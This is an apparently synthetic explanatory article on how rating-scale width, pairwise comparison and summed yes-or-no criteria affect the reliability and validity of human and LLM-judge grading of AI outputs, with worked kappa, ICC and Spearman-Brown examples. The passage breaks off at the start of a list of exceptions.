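# How rating scales and pairwise comparisons affect the grading of AI systems

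## Grading formats and how their reliability is measured

Much of what we know about the quality of an AI system comes from grading its outputs. A grader reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and records how good or how safe it is. The grader can be a person or a second language model following written instructions, which researchers call an LLM judge. LLM judges are fast and cheap, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe them as the dominant way to evaluate language models. Developers use the grades to rank models, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and guide training.

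Grades come in several formats. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a lease. The summary reads well and gets the rent and the length of the tenancy right, but leaves out the notice period. It would fail a pass-or-fail test that requires every obligation in the lease. It might earn a 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, or a 68 on a scale of 0 to 100. A grader comparing it with a second summary that includes the notice period but misstates the rent might prefer the first.

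These grades carry different information. The "fail" does not show what the summary did well. The 68 looks more precise than the 3, but it is unclear whether the same grader would have distinguished a 68 from a 71. The preference for the first summary does not show whether either one is good enough to give to a tenant.

In an absolute rating, sometimes called pointwise scoring, the grader scores one output on its own, for example as pass or fail, from 1 to 5, or from 0 to 100. In a pairwise comparison, the grader chooses between two outputs and may be allowed to declare a tie. Converting many such choices into a score for each system requires a further calculation, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses.

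A numerical scale has a range, which is the lowest and highest number it allows, and a granularity, which is how many distinct scores the grader may give. A scale of 0 to 10 in whole numbers and a scale of 0 to 5 in half points have different ranges but the same granularity, 11 scores. Graders tend to ignore some of the available scores. A grader who may give any whole number from 0 to 100 but nearly always gives 70, 75, 80, 85 or 90 has an effective granularity of about five. Many scales come with anchors, which are descriptions or examples of what a given score means, partly so that graders use the numbers in the same way.

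### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, expresses it as the ratio of true variance to the sum of true variance and error variance. Absolute agreement is a narrower idea, referring to how closely two graders give the same number, not just the same order. Validity is whether the scores track the quality they are meant to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid, but low reliability limits validity because noise cannot track any quality.

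An LLM judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still wrong. Norman and colleagues ran 16 LLM judges several times over the same pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability, 0.992 out of a possible 1. It also had the worst position bias of the 21 judges in the wider study. Its win rate for the answer shown first differed by 19 percentage points from the 50% expected when each pair is shown in both orders. Its verdicts therefore often depended on the answers' positions, and did so in the same way on repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem, with a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. High reliability was easy to achieve here because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero.

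Validity also depends on the standard used. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the standard is human experts' preference between two chatbot answers, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the standard is which answer is objectively correct.

### Exact agreement, chance and kappa

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items to which two graders give the same score. Some matches happen by chance. Two graders who ignore the items and choose at random among $m$ scores, using each equally often, still match on about $1/m$ of the items. Chance agreement is therefore 50% for pass or fail, 20% with five scores, 10% with ten, and about 1% with the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. Raw agreement tends to fall as a scale gains scores, even if nobody judges any worse, so a drop in exact agreement from a five-point to a ten-point scale doesn't by itself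 show that grading became less reliable. Chance agreement depends on how many scores the graders actually use. If both use only the same five numbers out of 101, and use them equally often, they will match by chance 20% of the time.

Uneven use pushes chance agreement up. Take a safety test in which two graders each pass 90% of the outputs. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, so an observed agreement of 85% is barely an achievement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

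$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each score. Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the safety test it is 0.17.

Safety evaluations often have this problem because the failures they look for tend to be rare. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, graded on seven criteria such as whether the reply validates a delusion. The researchers chose kappa because they expected most judgements to be negative. Three LLM judges reached overall kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the consensus of human graders, but values on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

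Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely on the same data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one dominant category. (Those figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, which could come from one dominant category among several or from two categories used equally often.) Some reported gaps, though, have little to do with chance. Norman and colleagues found that exact match on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for all 21 of their judges, and they attribute this to chance agreement. But with three labels and a chance level of one third, an exact match of 85% gives a kappa of 0.78, whereas they report about 0.48. Their exact-match figure excludes the items that the human graders called ties, which probably explains much of the difference.

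Plain kappa has another weakness on a numerical scale: it counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete miss, no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *TripleGrader* (2026), which describes a platform for human annotation, writes out the quadratic version for whole-number grades from 0 to $N$, with $N = 10$:

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{N^2}, \qquad \kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\, O_{i,j}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\, E_{i,j}}$$

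$O_{i,j}$ is how often one grader gives $i$ while the other gives $j$, and $E_{i,j}$ is how often that pair would be expected by chance. The penalty is 0.01 for a one-point difference, 0.25 for a five-point difference and 1 for a ten-point difference. If every grade is identical, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

Adding categories to a scale can lower exact agreement but raise quadratic weighted kappa, even when the graders' underlying judgements stay the same. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, showed that quadratic weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of categories under a broad variety of conditions. Linearly weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements in proportion to the distance between the two scores, seems less sensitive to the number of categories.

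Krippendorff's alpha, a measure from the same family, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing scores and any number of graders, and the analyst can choose how heavily to weight disagreements of different sizes. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses it to measure how far an LLM judge agrees with itself over repeated runs, treating each run as a separate grader.

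### Correlation and the intraclass correlation

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and a rank correlation such as Spearman's measures how similarly two graders order the items. Neither changes if one grader adds a point to every score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics because an LLM judge that is uniformly too strict can correlate highly with human examiners and still fail papers that they would pass. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a two-step test for a similar reason. An LLM judge must first reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the human consensus, and its kappa is then compared with the average kappa among the human graders.

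The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) handles order and offset in one number. It rests on a model that splits each score into four parts:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the score that grader $j$ gives to item $i$. The overall mean is $\mu$, and $\alpha_i$ is how far item $i$ is above or below it. The rater term $\beta_j$ is grader $j$'s habitual leniency or severity, which shifts their scores for all items equally. The error term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ contains everything else, including random slips and personal taste, such as one grader's fondness for bullet points. As ten Hove and colleagues explain, separating slips from taste generally requires each grader to score each item more than once, which is tedious for people but easy for an LLM judge.

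Reliability in the absolute-agreement sense is then the variance of the item term divided by the variance of all three varying terms together:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_\alpha}{\sigma^2_\alpha + \sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}$$

Nobody observes these variances directly. The usual estimate for a single grader, ICC(A,1), works from mean squares, which are measures of spread computed from the table of scores. For $n$ items and $k$ graders it is

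$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{n\,(MS_I - MS_E)}{n\,MS_I + k\,MS_R + (nk - n - k)\,MS_E}$$

$MS_I$ is $k$ times the variance of the item averages, $MS_R$ is $n$ times the variance of the graders' averages, and $MS_E$ measures the remaining variation. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ICC(A,1) to compare human and LLM scores on three scoring ranges.

A small case shows what it does. One grader gives three items the scores 1, 2 and 3, and another gives the same items 3, 4 and 5. The Pearson correlation is 1.0, because the second set is the first set plus two. For the ICC, the item averages are 2, 3 and 4, with a variance of 1, so $MS_I = 2 \times 1 = 2$. The graders' averages are 2 and 4, with a variance of 2, so $MS_R = 3 \times 2 = 6$. Nothing is left over, and $MS_E = 0$. The formula gives

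$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{3 \times (2 - 0)}{3 \times 2 + 2 \times 6 + 1 \times 0} = \frac{6}{18} = 0.33$$

Put as variances, the items contribute 1 and the graders contribute 2, so a third of the variation comes from the items.

Whether 0.33 or 1.0 better describes reliability depends on how the scores are used. If one LLM judge grades every system in a ranking, its leniency shifts all the scores equally and their order stays the same. The consistency ICC, ICC(C,1), leaves rater variance out of the denominator and gives 1.0 here. But if the rule is "release only at 4 or above", two points of leniency decide the outcome. Differences in leniency also matter when a laboratory splits the outputs among several graders and pools the results, or changes its judge between model versions. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, treat agreement as a question of whether the judges are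 interchangeable. In their example with four judges and six items, the agreement coefficient is 0.29 and the consistency coefficient is 0.71. Averaging the four judges' scores raises the agreement coefficient to 0.62, since individual leniencies partly cancel. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise reporting both coefficients when they differ, because the gap is a sign of systematic differences between graders.

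The remaining measure is the normalised mean absolute error (nMAE), which is the average distance between two sets of scores divided by the width of the range. In the small case the distance is always 2 on a range that is 4 wide, so the nMAE is 0.5. Lower is better. Dividing by the width makes results on a 0-to-5 scale comparable with results on a 0-to-100 scale, but a judge can easily get a low nMAE when scores bunch together. If all the human scores lie between 60 and 80 out of 100, a judge that answers 70 every time has an nMAE of at most 0.10, even though it cannot tell the items apart.

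The choice of measure can matter more than one might expect. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients*, a paper from the 2017 meeting of the Psychometric Society, reports 20 coefficients for each of four data sets, with very different values for the same data. The small case behaves the same way:

| Measure | What it rewards | Scores 1, 2, 3 against 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Identical scores only | 0% |
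| Quadratic weighted kappa | Identical or nearby scores, beyond chance | 0.25 |
| Pearson correlation | A straight-line relation | 1.0 |
| Spearman rank correlation | The same order | 1.0 |
| ICC(C,1) | The same differences between items | 1.0 |
| ICC(A,1) | The same numbers, relative to how much the items differ | 0.33 |
| nMAE (lower is better) | A small average distance | 0.5 |

Weighted kappa and ICC(A,1) differ here mainly because there are only three items. With many items in the same pattern, both come to 0.25.

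### When the items are too much alike

Reliability is the ratio of the variance in output quality to the total variance in scores, so it can fall even if the graders get no worse and their average error in points stays the same. Suppose quality has a variance of 4, and leniency and error together add a variance of 1. Reliability is then 4/5, or 0.80. Now suppose the same graders, grading as they did before, score only the outputs of a few strong systems. If the variance in quality drops to 1, reliability drops to 0.50. At a quality variance of 0.25, it is 0.20. Statisticians call this restriction of range, meaning the range of quality among the items, not the range of the scale. It also lowers Pearson correlations, because the differences in quality shrink relative to the noise.

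A reliability coefficient therefore describes a grader together with a set of items, which makes coefficients hard to compare across tasks. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three LLM judges score factual correctness on two kinds of task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for answers to questions and 0.55 for summaries. Factual errors may be harder to judge in a summary, or the summaries may have been closer to one another in quality. The two coefficients are not enough to distinguish these explanations; one would also need the spread of quality in each set and the size of the judges' errors in points.

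## How many points a scale needs: theory and human raters

A grader's impression of an answer is usually finer than the score they write down. On a five-point scale, a good answer and a slightly better one may both get a 4. To estimate how much detail a short scale loses, suppose that impressions can take any value and follow a normal distribution across many outputs, and that the grader reports the nearest of $k$ scores. Engineers face the same problem when they turn an analogue signal into a few digital levels. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (Max, 1960) shows how to place the levels to minimize the average squared error.

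In the best arrangement, each boundary lies halfway between two neighbouring levels, and each level equals the average of the values that fall within its boundaries. For a normal distribution with more than two levels, Max had to solve these conditions numerically. With five levels, the boundaries are 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean. A grader who used these boundaries would give the middle score to about 30% of outputs, the scores next to it to about 24% each, and the end scores to about 11% each.

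Let $D$ be the mean squared error that remains when the impressions have a variance of 1. Because each score is the average of the impressions behind it, the scores have a variance of $1-D$, and their covariance with the impressions is also $1-D$. The correlation between the two is therefore

$$\frac{1-D}{\sqrt{1 \times (1-D)}} = \sqrt{1-D}$$

For five levels, Max's $D$ is 0.080 and the correlation is 0.96. The last two columns of the table also allow for error in the impression itself, using a method explained below.

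| Scores available | $D$ | Correlation with the grader's impression | Correlation with true quality, one grader | Correlation with true quality, mean of two graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.044 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

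Most of the benefit comes from the first few points. Going from two points to three raises the correlation with the impression by 0.10, while going from five to ten raises it by 0.03. Evenly spaced levels do almost as well as Max's best ones, with correlations of 0.958 for five levels and 0.987 for ten.

Lopsided use of the scale does much more damage. If a pass-or-fail test passes 90% of outputs, the verdicts correlate at only about 0.58 with the underlying impression, compared with 0.80 when half pass. Unused scores add no information, so a 101-point scale that effectively uses only five scores is at best as good as a five-point scale.

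### A finer scale or a second grader

A grader's impression can also be wrong. Suppose a single grader's impressions have a reliability of 0.5, so half of their variance is error. Before rounding, they correlate with true quality at $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. Rounding multiplies this by the figure in the third column, because the reported score depends on quality only through the impression. A five-point scale gives 0.71 × 0.96 = 0.68 and a ten-point scale gives 0.71 × 0.99 = 0.70, and adding more points cannot raise the correlation above 0.71.

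A second grader helps far more. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average of $m$ ratings when each has reliability $r$:

$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

One five-point rating here has a correlation of 0.68 with true quality, so its reliability is 0.68² = 0.46. Averaging two ratings keeps the part that reflects quality and halves the error variance from 0.54 to 0.27, which raises the reliability to 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.27) = 0.63. The average therefore has a correlation of √0.63 = 0.79 with true quality. Rounding errors are not quite independent across graders, but the effect is negligible at this level of noise. Two graders who can only say pass or fail reach a correlation of 0.69, about the same as one grader with a seven-point scale. Averaging also allows scores between the printed ones, so two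 graders using whole numbers from 1 to 5 can produce nine different averages.

This depends on the graders making independent errors. If both overrate long answers and their errors correlate at 0.5, a second five-point rating raises the correlation with quality to about 0.74 instead of 0.79. The shared error also makes the graders look more accurate than they are. Their scores now correlate with each other at about 0.70, and an analyst who puts 0.70 into the formula will estimate a correlation with quality of 0.91. Running the same LLM judge twice is an extreme case, since Norman and colleagues found judges that repeated their position bias almost perfectly.

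Adding a second grader helps more than using a finer scale, but the difference shrinks as graders become more reliable. When a single grader's reliability is 0.9, moving from five points to ten raises the correlation with quality from 0.91 to 0.94. That is most of the gain a second grader would bring, because rounding causes much of the remaining error. A fine scale is therefore most useful for experts who can tell a 7 from an 8, and least useful for crowd workers who disagree about whether an answer is good at all.

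### What happens when people use longer scales

The calculation assumes that people round faithfully and that giving them more numbers doesn't change how they judge. Survey researchers have tested this for a century, mostly by asking people for their opinions. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Leicester, rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on eleven scales, circling a number on the scales with 2 to 11 points and writing one down for the 101-point scale. The order of the scales was random for each person. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

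| Points on the scale | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Validity (correlation with an overall rating) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of one item with its total over all scales | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
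| Preference: ease of use, out of 100 | 79 | 81 | 84 | 82 | 81 | 83 | 77 | 74 |
| Preference: lets me express my feelings, out of 100 | 18 | 40 | 64 | 69 | 73 | 76 | 73 | 79 |

The third row is the closest to the calculation above, because it compares a coarse rating with a finer measure of the same opinion. It rises steeply up to five points and is flat after about six, much as the theory predicts. (The two-point figure is higher than the theoretical 0.80, perhaps because each total includes the rating that it serves to check.)

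Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points and consider the popularity of five-point scales "less justified", but their tests only weakly support this. The five-point scale did not differ significantly from any longer one on any measure of reliability, validity or discriminating power they tested. The significant differences were mainly between scales of two, three or four points and longer ones. The case against five points rests mostly on respondents' preferences, since they felt that seven or more points let them express themselves better.

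The 101-point scale had significantly lower test-retest reliability than the eight- and nine-point scales, but some of the difference may be because respondents wrote a number instead of circling one.

The design has other limits. Everyone answered near-identical questions eleven times in one questionnaire, so people could carry answers over from one scale to the next, which would make the scales look more alike. The validity standard was a 0-to-100 rating by the same person on the same occasion. Test-retest reliability measures whether people repeat their own opinion of their own restaurant, whereas someone grading chatbot answers usually needs to know whether two graders agree about the same answer.

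Preston and Colman's review of older work includes some studies of agreement between raters. In 1954, Bendig found that agreement was roughly constant from three to nine points and lower at eleven. A 1985 simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer found gains up to seven points and no substantial gain from there to 100. In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) put the minimum at four points and found little to gain from seven onwards. They also warn that a scale with more points than people can distinguish may introduce new errors. Matell and Jacoby, however, compared scales of 2 to 19 points in 1971 and concluded that neither reliability nor validity depended on the number of points.

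Changing the scale can also change the scores. Dawes (2008), in *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, ran a telephone survey in which 300, 250 and 185 randomly selected members of the public answered the same eight questions on a five-, seven- or ten-point scale, respectively. After he converted all the answers to scores out of ten, the five- and seven-point scales had the same mean, while the ten-point mean was 0.3 lower (p = 0.04). The spread and shape of the scores barely changed. Dawes did not measure reliability, validity or preference, so his result doesn't show which scale is better, but it matters to anyone who converts old scores to a new scale. A release threshold of 8 out of 10 isn't necessarily as strict as 4 out of 5, and a drop of 0.3 between two versions of a chatbot could come entirely from a change of scale.

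#### A case for fewer points

*Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009), a working paper that became a journal article in 2014, provides the best evidence for shorter scales. It uses data from the European Social Survey, with more than 45,000 respondents in 23 countries. Interviewers read out statements such as "I love learning new things" and people said how far they agreed. About an hour later, three random groups answered some of the questions again on different scales, and the paper uses these repeated answers to compare the scales.

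Revilla and colleagues estimated the reliability and validity of each scale. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that is systematic rather than random. They define validity as the share of that systematic variation that reflects the person's opinion rather than their way of using the scale. (Preston and Colman measured validity as a correlation with another rating, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.) Reliability hardly changed, at 0.72, 0.72 and 0.71 for five, seven and eleven points, but validity fell from 0.75 to 0.56 and then 0.53. Revilla and colleagues suggest that a longer scale leaves more room for personal habits. For example, one person may treat 9 out of 11 as strong agreement on every question, while another always saves it for near-certainty.

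These habits can make data look better than they are. If two opinions have a true correlation of 0.40, Revilla and colleagues calculate that the answers would correlate at 0.39 on the five-point scale and 0.48 on the seven-point one. About 0.32 of the 0.48 comes from each person using the scale in the same way for both questions. Similarly, when one grader scores an answer for accuracy, clarity and tone on a long scale, the three scores could seem to agree because the grader uses the scale in the same way each time.

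Revilla and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that labelling could explain part of the difference, because nearly all the five-point scales had a verbal label on every point and the longer ones had labels only at the ends. Using an earlier estimate of the effect of labels, they calculate that full labelling would have raised the seven-point scale's overall quality (reliability times validity) from 0.39 to 0.42, still well below the five-point scale's 0.53. But that estimate didn't come specifically from agree-disagree questions, and other studies have had mixed results on whether labels help. Agree-disagree questions are also unusually awkward, because someone who thinks immigration is disastrous for the economy may disagree that it is merely "bad" and so get the same score as someone who thinks it is good. Revilla and colleagues expect that questions which ask directly about the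 quality of interest would benefit from more points. Most AI grading scales ask such direct questions.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In theory, going beyond about five points helps so little that labels, layout or the habits of a particular group of raters can easily outweigh the gain.

### Sliders and open-ended numbers for generated text

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text have mostly used short scales. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales, which typically have five or seven options. It also cites complaints by Anja Belz and Eric Kow that such scales are unintuitive, produce low agreement, and are unsuited to most of the usual statistics. The statistical problem arises because a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

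Belz and Kow compared discrete and continuous scales in 2011, and later papers describe their findings differently. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* says that the two kinds of scale led to similar results and that raters preferred continuous ones. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) cites the same work as showing that continuous scales have "distinct advantages". Both descriptions could be fair if the advantage was mainly that raters preferred continuous scales. That would match Preston and Colman's finding that respondents liked being able to express themselves on a 101-point scale but did not answer more consistently.

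Machine translation researchers have made the most use of fine scales. In direct assessment, which Yvette Graham and colleagues developed from 2013, an assessor sees one translation at a time and moves a slider between 0 and 100. The researchers then standardise the scores by subtracting each assessor's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If one assessor gives three translations 60, 70 and 80 and another gives them 20, 50 and 80, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. This removes differences in leniency and the personal habits that Revilla and colleagues blame for the poor performance of long scales. The researchers also include deliberately damaged translations, exclude assessors who fail to score them lower, and average many ratings for each system.

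The success of direct assessment is therefore evidence for the whole procedure, and it is hard to say how much the 101 points contribute. Most of the benefit could come from averaging and standardising, which would work on a seven-point scale too. But standardising removes the absolute level, so a standardised score can't show whether a translation is good enough to publish. It also unfairly lowers the scores of any system whose outputs happened to go to an assessor with an unusually good batch.

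Magnitude estimation has no fixed range. It comes from psychophysics, where researchers use it to measure how intense a sensation feels. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020), a work on judging search results, explains that the rater gives the first item any positive number and then chooses later numbers to reflect the relative differences. If the first answer gets 40 and the next seems twice as good, it gets 80. Many versions use a predefined reference item, or "modulus", according to *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017). Raters can always give a higher number, but two raters may have quite different ideas of what "twice as good" means for a paragraph of text.

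In 2018, Jekaterina Novikova and colleagues combined magnitude estimation with ranking in a method called RankME. Raters see several outputs together and give each a number relative to a reference. The organisers of a competition for text-generation systems used RankME to compare 20 entries and a baseline. Their report, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), justifies the choice by citing a significant increase in the consistency of human ratings over other methods. But RankME differs from an ordinary Likert scale in at least three ways: it has an open-ended range, it uses a reference item, and it shows several outputs side by side. Any of these could make raters more consistent, and a reference item would probably help on a five-point scale as well. The reference can also introduce bias. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue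 System Output* compares a fixed reference value of 100 with automatically calculated values, because raters might stay too close to the first number they see.

### Adding up yes-or-no criteria

A grader can produce a fine-grained score without a fine-grained scale by answering a list of yes-or-no questions about an output and adding up the results. Preston and Colman's validity figures, for example, use the total over five questions, so the "two-point" figure of 0.83 is for a score with six possible values.

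HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions, works this way. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, describes it as a set of 5,000 conversations with rubrics by physicians, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, such as whether the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for harmful or unwanted content. An LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each one, and the score is

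$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the list has two desirable criteria worth 10 and 5 points and one harmful one worth −8. A reply that meets the first and also the harmful one scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13%.

Ten equally weighted criteria allow 11 different totals, and unequal weights allow many more, but the bigger advantage is in reliability. The Spearman-Brown formula applies to criteria as well as to graders, with $r$ now the average correlation between two criteria across outputs. If $r$ is only 0.2, ten criteria together have a reliability of 10 × 0.2 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71, and their total correlates with quality at 0.85. The single grader in the earlier example could not exceed a correlation of 0.71 with quality, however many points the scale had. Ten criteria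 do better than that grader once their average correlation passes about 0.09. Specific questions probably also reduce the effect of graders' personal habits. Two people are more likely to agree on whether a lease summary gives the notice period than on whether its completeness deserves a 6 or a 7.

The calculation again assumes that the errors are independent, so that the criteria have only quality in common. But one grader usually answers the whole list, and a grader who likes the style of a reply may score it generously on every criterion. Suppose quality accounts for 0.2 of each criterion's variance and this generosity accounts for another 0.2. The criteria now correlate at 0.4, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.87. But the total correlates with quality at only 0.66, slightly worse than one five-point rating in the table. High agreement among criteria can therefore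 reflect the grader's bias as well as quality, and separating the two takes a second grader or an outside standard.

Overlapping criteria can also give one topic extra weight that the rubric's writer may not have intended. If a rubric for lease summaries has separate criteria for the rent's amount, currency and due date, but only one for the notice period, the rent gets three times the weight of the notice period. Weights matter most when one failure should decide the outcome. With ten equal criteria, a summary that misstates the rent but gets everything else right scores 90%, while one that gets the rent right but leaves out two minor details scores 80%, even though a tenant would rather have the second. Negative points, as in HealthBench, reduce this problem, and a rule that caps the score for certain failures removes it.

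The criteria also need to vary in difficulty. If nearly every output passes eight of the ten, only the other two separate good outputs from bad ones, and the total score has about three levels in practice. A wide scale is safer when nobody can write down in advance what makes an output good, as with the humour of a story, because a list covers only what its writers thought of.

#### The RAND comparison

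In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested summed criteria on tasks that experts had scored. The graders were five language models from 2024 and 2025. In the simplest method, the grader reads one rubric and returns a score. In the "list-of-items" method, it answers yes or no to each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the answers. Two of the tasks allow a direct comparison. BioTAQ has 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. Three biologists with doctorates scored every answer. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA online, which biologists scored from 0 to 6. The figures are nMAE against the experts' scores, so lower is better.

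| LLM judge | BioTAQ, one rubric | BioTAQ, summed items | TwistDNA, one rubric | TwistDNA, summed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

On BioTAQ, the three smaller models did better with separate items than with a single rubric, and the two larger models did worse. With 48 answers, only the difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many criteria at once. On TwistDNA, all five models had lower error with the single rubric.

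A third method did worse still. It used a language model to split each rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an algorithm to choose the weights that worked best on 85 artificial examples. Its error was higher than the single rubric's for every judge, both on student essays and on HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the error was almost the same on the essays (0.136 against 0.134) but more than twice as high on HarmBench (0.235 against 0.098). Dev and colleagues think the method fitted the artificial examples too closely, which would mean the weights were badly chosen.

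The standard of comparison may also have affected the results. Experts gave each essay one overall score from 1 to 6, so a judge that does the same is copying their procedure. The HarmBench standard is the sum of three people's yes-or-no votes. Dev and colleagues treat the middle values as partial compliance, but a 1 or a 2 could equally mean that the voters disagreed about a borderline reply. In that case, a tree that awards partial credit would lose accuracy whenever the voters were unanimous.

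None of these tests varied the number of points on a scale, and the errors came from LLM judges, so the tests don't change the findings about human raters. They are evidence against the idea that splitting a judgement into parts automatically improves it. Separate items helped only the weaker judges, and only on BioTAQ, where each question came with its own list of specific criteria.

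## Scale width with language model graders

An LLM judge can score an answer out of 100 as easily as out of 5. Whether the wider scale helps depends on what the scores are for. A developer who wants to replace a human panel needs the judge's scores to match those the panel would have given. Someone tracking a model over several months needs the same answer to get the same score each time. Someone ranking search results only needs the scores to put the best results at the top.

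### Matching the number a person would give

Li and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three ranges: 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the ranges in random order, in sessions at least about a week apart. Six LLM judges scored the same items: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B. For each range, the researchers averaged the human scores and the LLM scores separately for each item, then calculated the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the two sets of averages.

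| Range | Human-LLM ICC | nMAE (lower is better) | Reliability of the human average | Reliability of the LLM average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

In these figures, alignment is highest on the 0-to-5 scale, as the paper's subtitle states, but the lead over 0 to 100 is only 0.013. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives confidence intervals. If we treat the ICC as an ordinary correlation, 150 items give a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0-to-5 scale and 0.74 to 0.86 for 0 to 10. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because the same people scored the same items on every scale, so some of the error cancels. Calculating how much would require the item-by-item scores.

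A side experiment, in which Li and colleagues reran Llama and Gemini at several temperatures, also indicates how noisy the results are. They concluded that the order of the ranges was fairly stable, but Gemini's ICC with the human average on the 0-to-100 range was 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.784 at 1.0. That difference of 0.08, with the same items, people and range, is larger than the 0.048 gap between the best and worst ranges in the pooled result, although the pooled figure averages six judges and so should be less noisy than Gemini alone. In three of the eight combinations of model and temperature, the 0-to-100 range came last instead of the 0-to-10 range.

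The results by benchmark and by judge also contain several exceptions:

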